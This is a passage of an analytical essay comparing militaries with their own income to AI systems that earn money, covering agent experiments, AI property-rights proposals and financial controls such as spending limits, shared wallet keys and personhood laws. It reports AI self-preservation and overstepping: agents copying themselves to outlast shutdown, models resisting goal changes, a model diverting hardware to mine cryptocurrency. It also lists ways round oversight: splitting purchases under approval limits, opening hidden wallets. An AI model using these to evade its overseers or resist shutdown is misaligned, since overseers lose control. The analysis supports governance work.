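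Zhang and Shang tested a simple version of this. In all twelve main runs, the agents elected one agent to an office. In six runs the winner decided who could work on the puzzles, and in the other six the office was only a title and the computer assigned the puzzles at random. Inequality in work and energy was 0.085 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the winner had real control, and winners gave themselves more of the work. But giving one agent control also had a practical benefit, because there were fewer days on which nobody received a puzzle.

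In four further runs, an agent whose energy ran out could carry on as before. Transfers of energy between agents fell from 41 in the matching runs to one, but the agents still competed for the office and traded votes for promises of work. This is weak evidence about what agents would do in a real data centre, because there were so few runs and the models have learned from human writing about politics. Still, it suggests that control over scarce work can matter to agents even when they have no use for the income.

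How easily operators can overrule such a system depends on whether they have another way to run the equipment. Google's operators could switch off the AI cooling controls because the older rules still worked. If a company removed its backup system, or its staff forgot how to use it, the staff would still have the authority to override the AI but might have to shut down part of the data centre.

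## Would an AI system with its own income be as hard to control as a self-funded army?

An AI agent that funded itself would be easier to stop than a self-funded army, because it would run on computers that other people can turn off. A profitable AI system that a company or government relied on could be much harder to stop, even if it had no money of its own. The four properties that determine how far an army's income protects it (size, discretion, guarantee and secrecy) help to explain the difference.

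### Three AI systems with an income

| Property | Lone self-funding agent | AI-run division of a company | Hypothetical AI-operated military command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Covers all its running costs if it breaks even | Far exceeds its running costs | Covers part of its costs |
| Discretion | The agent decides | The company decides | The command decides, within its orders |
| Guarantee | Weak, because a host can close its account | Weak in law, but stronger while the company needs the profit | Strong if nobody else can do its work |
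| Secrecy | Outsiders may see payments without knowing who is behind them | The company can see the accounts | Military secrecy covers the accounts |

The lone agent has the most discretion but the weakest guarantee that it can keep operating. An army that loses its whole budget still has its barracks, weapons and soldiers, at least for a while, but an agent cannot run at all without a host.

An agent could reduce this weakness by copying itself to other hosts. According to Qu and colleagues, it can survive only if it starts new copies faster than others shut them down. Suppose that, on average, each copy starts another every 10 days and hosts find and close each copy after 8 days. Twenty copies would then shrink to four or five within 60 days. If the hosts took 12 days, the twenty would grow to about 54. Even then, an agent that began as a single copy would have an 83 per cent chance of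 dying out, because a host might close it before it spread. Money helps to pay for new copies, but the agent's survival also depends heavily on how quickly the hosts react.

An AI-run division has a weaker legal position, because the company owns the division's earnings and computers. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses "A-corps", companies that AI systems would run for human owners. An owner would not normally let the system spend the company's assets on its own goals. But the owner of a successful A-corp might give the system a "salary" by letting it use some of those assets as it chose.

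A company's dependence on an AI-run division could matter more than any salary the system receives. Suppose a company has 100 a year left after its other costs and must pay its lenders 50 of it. The AI-run division earns 60 of the 100. If the directors closed the division, the company would have 40 and could not pay its lenders in full. The directors could switch the system off in an afternoon, but doing so might bankrupt the company. The power of the purse works when an institution needs money from its overseers, so it would not work on a division whose earnings the company needs.

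### A hypothetical budget dispute

No armed force is known to have given an AI system a command with its own income, so this case is hypothetical. A country puts an AI system in charge of its air defence command. The system assigns crews, buys electricity and spare parts, and runs in the command's own data centre. The command costs 100 a year to run, and parliament funds the full amount. The command also earns 30 a year by renting spare computing capacity to civilian customers, and the law allows it to keep this income. So far it has spent all of it on extra equipment.

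In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes similar arrangements for civilian agents. The agents would use their own digital wallets to bid for computing power and would negotiate electricity prices directly with producers. Software would settle the payments.

The dispute is over surveillance flights near a neighbouring country. The flights cost 2 a year, and parliament wants to end them because they have caused a diplomatic quarrel. The defence minister could order the AI system to stop them. But the system forecasts that the home country would then detect fewer incoming aircraft, and the minister does not want to be blamed for a missed attack.

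1. Parliament bans the use of public money for the flights. The command pays for them from its rental income, and they continue.
2. Parliament cuts the command's budget from 100 to 80. The command uses another 20 of its rental income to fill the gap and still has 8 left.
3. A parliamentary committee asks whether the command needs the rental income. The AI system drafts the reply, and the committee has no staff who can check its figures.
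4. Parliament considers a ban on renting out computing capacity. The customers include hospitals that would need a year to move their records, so they ask legislators to delay the ban.
5. Parliament considers switching the system off. Technicians could do this within an hour, but the officers who used to run air defence have retired, and training replacements would take 18 months. Legislators value an end to the flights at 20 and put the expected cost of 18 months with weak air defences at 200, so they leave the system on.

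Parliament's low-cost threats in the first two steps fail because of the rental income. Without it, the ban on public money could have stopped the flights at once, just as Congress meant its ban to stop support for the Contras. The much more costly threat in the last step, to switch the system off, fails for lack of trained officers. If a standby crew reduced the cost of switching it off from 200 to 15, parliament could make that threat credibly.

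The committee's difficulty in the third step resembles a problem that *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes in government more widely. Whoever drafts documents and controls what reaches the ruler can take over the real decisions, while the ruler formally remains in charge. The AI system in the example could do this without lying, as long as nobody has another source of figures.

The AI system also does not need to want money or power, because it is following orders the minister refuses to change. The dispute is therefore largely between parliament and the minister, with the AI system as the minister's instrument. This resembles the alliance between Egypt's president and officers.

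### Where the comparison with armies fails

The hypothetical command is like an army because it is part of one, but most AI systems that earn money would lack three of an army's advantages.

The most obvious difference is that an army has weapons. The officers behind a reserved domain can threaten a return to authoritarian rule, which a chatbot cannot do however much money it has. Armies, like AI systems, depend on suppliers of fuel and electricity, but soldiers can seize a power station, while an ordinary AI agent has to pay for its power.

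Armies also have legal standing, either as part of the state or through foundations and companies. Pakistan's Fauji Foundation, for example, can own shares and defend them in court. Xu notes that an AI agent has no legal status and cannot open an ordinary bank account without a sponsor. If a shell company or trust holds the money for it, the agent still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

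Finally, an army's members have careers to protect. A Pakistani officer can hope for a building plot and a well-paid job after retirement, so thousands of people have a personal interest in the army's businesses. A language model has no career or retirement benefits to protect. Xu writes that machines have "no autonomous drive for survival or prosperity" and that people have to give them their goals.

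*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that this makes them safe. An AI system may seek resources because they help with almost any task. A system that has to clean a factory, for example, is more likely to succeed if it can gather the supplies it needs. A harmless goal could therefore lead to a conflict over resources, but the argument doesn't establish how often this would happen. The cleaning system might need only a few more supplies and have no use for the factory's money. The model that diverted hardware during training to mine cryptocurrency shows that such behaviour is possible, though one incident is little evidence of how common it is.

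### Human allies and the cost of switching off

People might want to protect an AI system even if it had no ambitions. Chile's copper levy lasted partly because right-wing parties benefited from not having to defend arms spending in public. The owners, employees and customers of a profitable AI system would have more direct reasons to defend it. Some users might do so out of affection. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) expects people to become protective of AI systems that seem dependent or vulnerable, and warns that others could exploit these feelings in political disputes.

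Governments could also come to rely on the revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several recent American proposals to tax AI use. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token a language model processes. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10 per cent surcharge on token charges, with the proceeds reserved for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3 per cent levy on revenue from model use.

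If customers spent $300 billion a year on tokens, a 10 per cent surcharge would raise $30 billion for displaced workers. A new safety rule that reduced spending by a fifth would then cost the workers' fund $6 billion a year. The people it supported would have a reason to oppose the rule, even though the AI systems had received none of the money. Unlike Chile's levy, which paid the armed forces directly, the surcharge would fund potential allies of the AI systems.

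Tax revenue does not always have this effect. Many governments have collected tobacco taxes for decades while making it harder to smoke. Their budgets depend on tobacco far less than Chile's arms purchases depended on copper, so the size of the revenue probably matters. It also matters who receives the revenue. If a foreign company owns the AI systems that a country uses, much of the profit leaves as licence fees. The country's government then has less revenue to protect, but probably also less control over the systems.

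An AI system used in public services could be hard to switch off even if it brought in no revenue. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) asked survey participants to imagine a tax office that had laid off many of its auditors after introducing AI. The remaining staff no longer had the expertise to question the system and were almost forced to trust it. The scenario was invented to test people's reactions, so it is not evidence that any tax office is in this position, but it shows how saving on salaries could remove the people needed to run the office without AI.

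*The Chancellor Trap* describes a less extreme, real case from Australia, where an automated system issued debt notices to welfare recipients. Officials presumed that the notices were correct, so poor people had to prove them wrong, and many could not. The government had counted on savings from the scheme and defended it for years before scrapping it in 2020. The software only compared income records and played no part in that defence. Ending the scheme was politically embarrassing, but it did not leave the country without an essential service, as switching off the hypothetical air-defence system would.

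### States that no longer need their citizens

A government that depends on taxes has to keep its citizens productive and willing to pay, much as an army that depends on the budget has to keep parliament willing to fund it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could free governments from this need without a coup or any AI system deliberately seeking power.

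Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep governments and economies working in their interests. People have explicit influence when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because neither governments nor economies can function without their work. The researchers think the implicit kind is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

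In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI systems did most of this work, workers would earn much less and pay much less tax. Suppose a state raises 80 per cent of its revenue from wages and household spending and 20 per cent from company profits. If half the population stopped working and buying in protest, the state would lose 40 per cent of its revenue. If automation reduced the share from wages and spending to 30 per cent and raised the share from profits to 70 per cent, the same protest would cost the state only 15 per cent.

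The public also has influence through the security forces. Soldiers and police come from the population and can refuse orders, or let a government fall, as Indonesian and Egyptian commanders did. A ruler might prefer AI systems because, as long as the ruler could control them, they would not "form independent power bases" or disobey for moral reasons. An obedient AI force would prevent generals from defying the government, but it would also remove a limit on what a government can do to its people.

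Competition would make it hard to resist handing decisions to AI systems. A company that kept people in charge might lose customers to one that let AI systems decide faster, and a state might fear falling behind its rivals. People as a whole could lose influence even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. The whole state would then have off-budget income, as some armies do, and citizens would lose the power of the purse. *Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI now, before they lose any reason to look after their citizens, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend oil money on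 public jobs and services but give citizens little political power. The comparison is therefore better evidence that governments with such income can ignore demands for representation than that they will let people starve. Strong institutions may keep governments responsive, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

Taxing AI could also make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue to redistribute money to people, but they warn that citizens would then depend on the state for income while the state depended less on them. They call this a shifted burden, because the tax deals with lost wages by giving more power to a government that has less reason to listen to citizens. They expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

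### Replies to Gradual Disempowerment

Some published replies question whether the loss of tax revenue would matter so much. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz does not think the link between taxation and representation is that crucial. Many countries gave the vote to people who paid little direct tax, which supports this doubt. But he is not optimistic, and thinks stopping AI systems from displacing people would take coordination on an unprecedented scale.

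*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, accepts that states could lose their reason to serve citizens whose work has no economic value, but disputes that all humans would lose power. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, power would pass to investors, business executives and government officials. This is closer to what happened in Egypt, where the president and the officers, rather than the companies themselves, gained power from military businesses. But it may make little practical difference to most citizens whether a small elite or nobody controls the AI systems.

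Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account for leaving out opposition. The account describes feedback that makes the loss of influence worse, but none that slows it down. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, and governments to respond to them, well before humans lose control. The history of Chile's copper levy partly supports this, because the Milicogate fraud helped to end the levy. But reform took 29 years of elected government, even though the reformers never lost their votes.

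*How to Count AIs* also relies on votes. It acknowledges that successful A-corps would accumulate resources, but argues that humans could still elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that elections can continue while politicians rely on AI systems to tell them what the law is, which laws to pass and how to write them. The disagreement is about whether voting gives people enough power when the state no longer needs their work. Past democracies offer little evidence on this because they all needed their citizens' work.

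### The case for giving AI systems property

Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on AI ownership of assets as a possible remedy. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, recommend nearly the opposite. They think AI systems roughly as capable as people should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, because these rights would give the systems a reason to keep the peace.

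Salib and Goldstein start with current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. If the system's goals differ from the developer's, the developer has a reason to switch it off or retrain it. A system that could foresee this would have a reason to resist, and Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing models resisted changes to their goals. They represent the conflict with illustrative payoffs.

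| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans do not attack | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

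Threatening to punish the AI system would not help much, because it already expects people to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off would not be credible, since people could withdraw it whenever they began to fear the system. Trade, however, benefits both sides. People might provide computing power, for example, in return for a new vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 from each trade, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have gained from a surprise attack.

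This only works if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could continue even if AI systems became better than people at every task. A system might pay people to maintain its data centres if its own computing time was worth more elsewhere. They accept that trade would fail if people used energy that AI systems valued more than human work.

The model also leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but if the two sides are too impatient, no number of trades is enough. If each side values every trade at a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is greater than 0.9994. With one trade a day, peace is the better choice if both sides discount the future by less than about 20 per cent a year. With one trade a week, the limit is about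 3 per cent. These figures depend on invented payoffs, but they show that peace needs frequent trade and confidence that the trade will last.

Even with trade, a side that is sure it will be attacked does better to attack. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, attacking is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to attack. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, partly to show that people intend to cooperate.

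They also say the rights would make things worse if a system of roughly human ability used its property to become more powerful, until it had little to fear from a war and little to gain from trade. A successful AI business might do this, because computing power is an obvious thing for it to buy. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, so their proposal depends on people being able to enforce that rule against systems that are growing richer.

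### What peace cost in countries with military businesses

Prina found that coup attempts were rarer in autocracies whose armies had companies, although it is unclear how far the companies caused the difference. This finding closely parallels Salib and Goldstein's argument, because in both cases a group that could use force receives something it would risk losing in a fight. Both cases also involve promises that are hard to believe, since officers may doubt that an elected government will keep paying them well, and an AI system may doubt that people will leave it running.

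Salib and Goldstein rely on other evidence, about trade and conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings show that trade can reduce conflict among people, who have similar needs and abilities. Armies are a better comparison for AI systems in one respect, because they are much stronger than the civilians who try to control them.

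Rulers who let their armies go into business gave up tax revenue, fair competition and some of parliament's control over the military. Citizens bore much of the loss, while the ruler got most of the protection. The next ruler might not be protected, and Egypt's army overthrew the elected president in 2013. Giving AI systems property rights might harm the public less, because voluntary trade benefits both sides, whereas military companies often profit from tax exemptions and conscript labour. But developers would have to give up ownership of their systems, and people would lose an easy way to cut off an AI system's money.

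A lack of conflict would not show that people were in control, just as a lack of coups does not show that civilians control an army. AI systems could keep every contract, never attack anyone and still end up owning most of the world's wealth. Salib and Goldstein's plan would then have prevented a catastrophic war, as intended, but the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would still have happened.

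Salib and Goldstein consider the objection that the rights might be impossible to withdraw. They expect people would unite to override the rights if AI systems did something frightening, such as trying to seize power. This is plausible after a sudden attack, but less convincing if AI systems grow richer every year. Pakistan's military businesses have expanded for decades without any single event prompting a government to take them away.

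### Would the rights rule out an off-switch?

*The case for AI property rights* argues that AI systems with property would hesitate to take it from humans, because their own might be taken next. But Pakistan's armed forces have misused civilian land with little risk to their own, since property owners with enough power can respect each other's claims and ignore everyone else's.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes going further by giving AI systems inalienable ownership of the computing power they need and of their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It predicts that they would remain loyal because they would want legal protection from each other as well as from humans. If they did not remain loyal, people would have no lawful way to take the computing power back. In the terms used for military income, the guarantee of computing power would be almost absolute.

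Critics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, fear that rights for AI would make it harder to justify a compulsory off-switch. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that under existing law a state can dissolve the companies it creates, so it could also dissolve an AI system with the legal status of a company. Even if some future AI system had the fundamental rights of a human being, they argue, US law would allow the authorities to suspend it and save its weights and current state. They compare this to quarantine or pretrial detention.

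A legal power is useful only if somebody is willing to use it. Pakistan's cabinet could lawfully close the army's two large contractors, but no cabinet has done so. This reply also conflicts with the case for property rights, because an AI system has less reason to trust the peace if a government can easily dissolve the system. Alexander and Simon suggest that company-like rights may be too weak to secure cooperation when an AI system's survival is at stake. Stronger rights would make the promise more credible, but they would also make the income harder to take away.

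Reversible suspension might be a compromise, because the system would lose time but continue to exist. It would not solve the problem of dependence, however, because the country in the hypothetical dispute would be without its main air-defence system during the suspension.

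## Which financial controls have worked on armies, and which could be applied to AI systems?

Chile has brought its armed forces' copper money into the state budget, and China's army has given up its companies. Indonesia banned military business but left officers in charge of most of it. The reforms went furthest where officers lost practical control of the money, regardless of who legally owned it. Companies and researchers are developing similar controls for AI systems, which also depend on who can actually move the money.

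### Five controls on military money

| Control | What it prevents | Where it has worked or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single treasury account | Officers spending income that never reaches the finance ministry | Chile's copper money now goes into the general budget, while Egypt's military agencies keep their profits |
| Annual appropriation | Income that continues without legislators' consent | Chile's Congress now votes on the arms fund every year, subject to a minimum |
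| Independent audit, including secret items | Theft and hidden income | Chile's state auditor can examine the arms fund, while Indonesia's military foundations avoided state audits |
| Ban on commercial activity | Officers starting or running businesses | China enforced its 1998 order over two decades, while Indonesia's ban left the foundations alone |
| Transfer to a civilian owner | Officers keeping custody of existing companies | Egypt has promised sales since 2018 and completed hardly any |

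A single treasury account is one government account that receives all public revenue and pays all public bills. Sayigh recommended in 2022 that Egypt's military agencies pay the net income from their civilian work into the treasury, even if the government then spent it on defence. If the agencies kept any of that income, he recommended that the government cut the defence budget by the same amount.

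Deducting an army's own income from its budget gives officers a reason to hide that income. Suppose parliament wants the army to have 100 a year, and a military company earns 10. If officers report the 10, the treasury pays the army 90. If they hide it, the treasury pays the full 100 and the army ends up with 110. The deduction therefore works only if auditors can find the money.

Armies often object that audits would reveal secrets to an enemy. A common solution is to give a few auditors security clearance and have them report the sensitive details in confidence. Egypt's military says it follows the government's procurement and audit rules more conscientiously than civilian bodies do. Sayigh replies that outside agencies must be able to verify this. He wants civilians instead of officers to run the Administrative Monitoring Authority, and its investigators to have power over the military's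 civilian businesses.

Annual votes are more useful if legislators know what they are paying for. Under Chile's new system, the defence minister must give Congress an investment plan based on the country's defence policy, and later report on the plan's progress. SIPRI expects this to correct a long-standing mismatch between Chile's arms purchases and its strategic planning. An annual vote can also take account of the economy. The copper levy took money that Chile could have saved in its stabilisation fund for a recession, and the OECD called the levy "highly inappropriate from a budgetary point of view".

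Sayigh proposed transferring Egypt's military companies to a civilian owner in stages. The Ministry of Military Production's companies would move first, because most already come under public-sector company law. The Arab Organization for Industrialization would follow after a change in its legal status. Sayigh thought the Defence Ministry's own companies would be easier to convert than they would have been a few years earlier, because President Sisi had approved selling shares in them to private investors. A separate company with its own security rules would keep arms production. He did not think anyone could dismantle the military economy in the foreseeable future, so he aimed to make it more open and slow its growth.

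Transparency International lists warning signs for foreign missions that assist other countries' armed forces. The signs include laws or practices that exempt the forces from transparency rules, and reports that senior officers own or manage businesses. A mission can respond by withholding its own aid, but the IMF's experience in Egypt suggests that this has little effect if other donors keep paying.

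### Floors, foundations and replacement money

Chile abolished the copper levy but kept a funding floor for the new arms fund. SIPRI objects that the floor favours the armed forces over other public services and applies even when money is short. It concludes that reforming military privileges is slow and difficult.

Exemptions for foundations have done more damage. Indonesia's ban left companies owned by military foundations and cooperatives in place because officials treated them as private. A rule based on who appoints the managers and decides how to spend the profits would have covered them. Such a rule would also cover Pakistan's foundations, although a government would still need the will to enforce it.

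Governments have also taken income away without replacing it. Indonesia's 2004 law gave battalions nothing in place of the fees they collected, and Ecuador's president let an oil levy expire in 1999 while also proposing to cut the military budget. China's leaders, by contrast, raised the defence budget as they took the army's companies away. But replacement money does not guarantee success. Indonesia's defence budget later rose by far more than the military's companies earned, and officers still kept the companies.

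It is hard to say how much any of these controls achieved by itself. SIPRI thinks Chile's civilian authorities were strong enough by the early 2010s to start reducing military privileges, several years before the levy ended. If so, the controls may work mainly for governments that already have some power over their armies. Developers and cloud companies have much more power over today's AI systems, so they could introduce controls before they face resistance.

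### An owner of record and a spending limit

The simplest counterpart to a civilian owner is a person or company that legally owns whatever an AI system earns. This is already the normal arrangement, because American law does not recognise AI systems as persons. The Ohio General Assembly's bill *H. B. No. 469* would write it into statute by attributing all assets that an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for the system's "development, deployment, or operation".

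A laboratory could develop an agent that a shop deploys and a contractor operates. Each would have an argument for keeping any money the agent earns, and each could blame the other two for any damage it causes. The bill's separate liability rules put most of the responsibility on the owner or user, but "owner" includes anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system.

Spending limits restrict what an agent can do with its owner's money. Financial technology companies are designing cards that let AI agents spend on anything from a single transaction to a recurring budget, according to the payments news site PYMNTS (*AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test*, 2026). Walmart planned to let customers set limits for agents and approve purchases before they go through, according to Cross (*AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, 2026). The payments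 processor FIS has called for virtual cards that also restrict an agent to a list of approved merchants.

An agent can stay within its spending limit and still buy something its owner did not want. As Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Suppose a company gives an agent $5,000 a month for office software, and the agent spends $3,000 of it on extra servers for itself. A card with a $5,000 limit would allow the payment, but a list of approved merchants could block it. Similarly, a parliament controls an army more closely when it votes money for specific purposes.

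A limit on the owner's card also doesn't restrict money the agent gets from other sources. If customers pay the agent directly in cryptocurrency, it has off-budget income and can spend more than the card's limit.

### Who holds the keys?

An agent can buy things without having money of its own. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that companies should let agents draw on funds they have permission to use. The company keeps custody of the money and can withdraw the permission. This is close to a single treasury account, since the agent's earnings go to the company and the company funds its spending.

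Cryptocurrency wallets can provide a similar safeguard by requiring more than one secret key. In a common arrangement, any two of three keys can authorise a payment. If the owner, a specialist custodian and the agent each hold one key, the agent can propose a payment but can't make it alone. The owner and the custodian can together empty the wallet without the agent's cooperation.

This protection depends on the other key holders, and someone who has to approve 500 small payments a day will probably stop reading them. The agent could also create a second wallet in seconds and ask customers to pay into that one. The owner would notice only by comparing sales with receipts. Auditors face the same problem with an army's hidden companies.

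### Checking who is behind an agent

Banks and payment companies could refuse to deal with an agent until they know who is responsible for it. *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, in November 2026. Cross writes that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab are blocking unauthorised agents from moving customers' money.

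Identifying an AI agent is easier than knowing what it is allowed to do. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* (June 2026) found that systems for checking agents' identity and authority had not kept pace with interest in the technology.

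Blocking agents may also encourage evasion. A customer who wants an agent to pay bills could give it their password, and the agent would then look like an ordinary customer to the bank. Banning agents without offering an approved alternative would have the same weakness as banning military business without replacing the income.

Cloud companies could also carry out checks, because an AI system needs computers to run on. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. This would show who opened an account, but not whether that person or an AI system now controls it. It would also leave out domestic customers and foreign cloud companies.

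*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more elaborate system of digital credentials. For example, a marketplace could give an agent a signed certificate that it has completed its past transactions, and a buyer could check the signature before dealing with the agent. Regulators could revoke an agent's credentials, and governments might make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, present these as possible designs and do not test them.

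The credentials would be little use if one agent could obtain many identities. With a limit of $100 per identity, an agent with 100 identities could spend $10,000. To prevent this kind of fraud in schemes meant to benefit people, Tomašev and colleagues propose "proof of personhood", which would require each account to belong to a different human. The system might verify each person with an iris scan or through other people who know them. But people could sell or lend their verified accounts.

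The same proposal includes identities that an agent or its owner could control without any central authority. They would let others recognise an agent wherever it went, which helps with accountability. They could also make its identity harder to take away, so a regulator's ability to cut off an agent would depend largely on whether banks and hosts required credentials that the regulator could revoke.

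### Computing power for a fixed period

The US Constitution does not let Congress fund the army for more than two years at a time. An owner could similarly give an AI system computing power for 30 days at a time, and the system would stop unless a person renewed it. This would be technically simple because cloud companies already rent computing power by the hour or for longer fixed terms.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar system, in which agents receive credits at intervals and bid for shared resources such as computing power. They want to distribute resources fairly and adapt as people's priorities change, but regular allocations could also limit an agent's independence. For that, the credits would have to expire. Chile's armed services built up large reserves of unspent copper money, and an agent that saved its credits could likewise keep operating through several missed allocations.

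Automatic renewal would defeat the purpose of requiring renewal. A company that depends on an AI system would be tempted to automate renewal, because forgetting to renew could shut down the business. Renewal would then become a formality, as an army's annual budget does when no legislator is willing to reject it.

Owners could also require separate approval before a system acquires more computing power. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that higher bids for shared resources might need additional approval. Anthropic set a stricter rule for its office shop, requiring a person to approve every purchase, but the rule covered stock rather than computing power.

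An approval threshold on each purchase is easy to avoid. If purchases above $1,000 need approval, an agent can spend $18,000 by making twenty purchases of $900. A limit on total spending would prevent this if it also covered the agent's copies, but it would miss gains in efficiency. AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs gave Google more usable capacity without new chips. A similar improvement could let a system do more within the same limit, so owners would have to monitor what it does as well as what it buys.

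### Laws against AI personhood and property

In 2022 Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood, *House Bill 720* (Idaho Legislature, 2022). The current text, *Personhood Status* (Idaho Code, 2023), denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Code, 2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects. These lists reflect the laws' origins, which *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes as a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature as well as to the prospect of sentient AI.

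AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four states with bans, adding North Dakota and Tennessee. Liebman disagrees about North Dakota, where legislators removed the prohibition from the bill before passing it in 2023, leaving only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law of April 2026 also defines "person" in the state's code, and according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), the definition excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine.

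Other states have considered similar bills. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and a Senate committee approved it in April, but PolicyRisk's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no vote by the full Senate. In September, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a law that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

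Ohio's bill deals most directly with money. It would deny AI systems the legal capacity to own, control or hold title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. It would also bar them from serving as directors or managers of companies. The bill had three committee hearings in the autumn of 2025, but *House Bill 469* (Ohio House of Representatives) shows no committee vote.

AI Frontiers expects the enacted laws to have little immediate effect, because AI systems have no legal rights anyway. The laws mainly stop judges from recognising such rights. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises the laws and bills in nine states for having no expiry date, and suggests requiring legislators to renew them after ten years. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court.

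### Does title matter if the system has the key?

A law that denies AI agents ownership of their earnings works well when somebody else holds the money. If an agent's earnings are in a bank account, a court can order the bank to pay them to the agent's owner, and the agent, unlike Pakistan's Fauji Foundation, has no legal standing to contest the order.

The law is much weaker when only the AI system can use a wallet's key. Under Ohio's bill, AI systems are not legal entities capable of "controlling" digital assets, but a statute cannot stop software from signing a payment. A court could award the money to the system's owner and still have no way to move it.

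Legal title might help indirectly even then, because the agent has to spend the money somewhere. If the money legally belongs to a person, a cloud company that knowingly accepts it without that person's consent could face a claim. This would give the company a reason to ask who is paying. Legal title would not help if the company were abroad, or if nobody could identify the money's owner.

Companies provide another way around these laws. Idaho's statute expressly preserves the legal personhood of existing companies, and AI Frontiers points out that the enacted laws do not specify whether an AI system may run one. A company could own property that the system controls in practice, much as Indonesia's foundations owned companies that officers controlled. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the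 legal status of companies operated through AI.

Ohio's bill would close part of this gap by barring AI systems from serving as directors or holding other company offices, but a company could comply by appointing a human director who signed whatever the system proposed. The bill would also let injured people pursue a parent company if they could prove it had deliberately left its AI subsidiary too poor to pay damages.

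AI Frontiers suggests narrower laws, such as a ban on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. These would address custody directly, but a complete ban would also stop useful agents from paying their owners' bills. A better rule might allow access only when a person or company can freeze the account and recover the money. This rule would still not cover private wallets, and AI Frontiers concedes that a sufficiently powerful AI system might build up wealth without any legal status.

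### Should AI agents have a separate economy?

Tomašev and colleagues propose controlling the whole "sandbox economy", their term for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with each other. It can arise by accident or by design, and it is more permeable the more it and the human economy affect each other. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people change course.

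They want some separation mainly because AI agents act so quickly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices before people could react. AI agents that negotiate with each other thousands of times a second might cause something similar in other markets. A barrier could contain the damage, but the researchers accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents have to buy from and sell to people.

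They therefore suggest that agents might use their own currency, with some human oversight when anyone exchanges it for ordinary money. The exchange would work rather like a single treasury account, because all money leaving the agents' economy would pass through a point that people could watch. An agent that had earned 10,000 credits would have to go through the exchange to pay a host that accepted only dollars.

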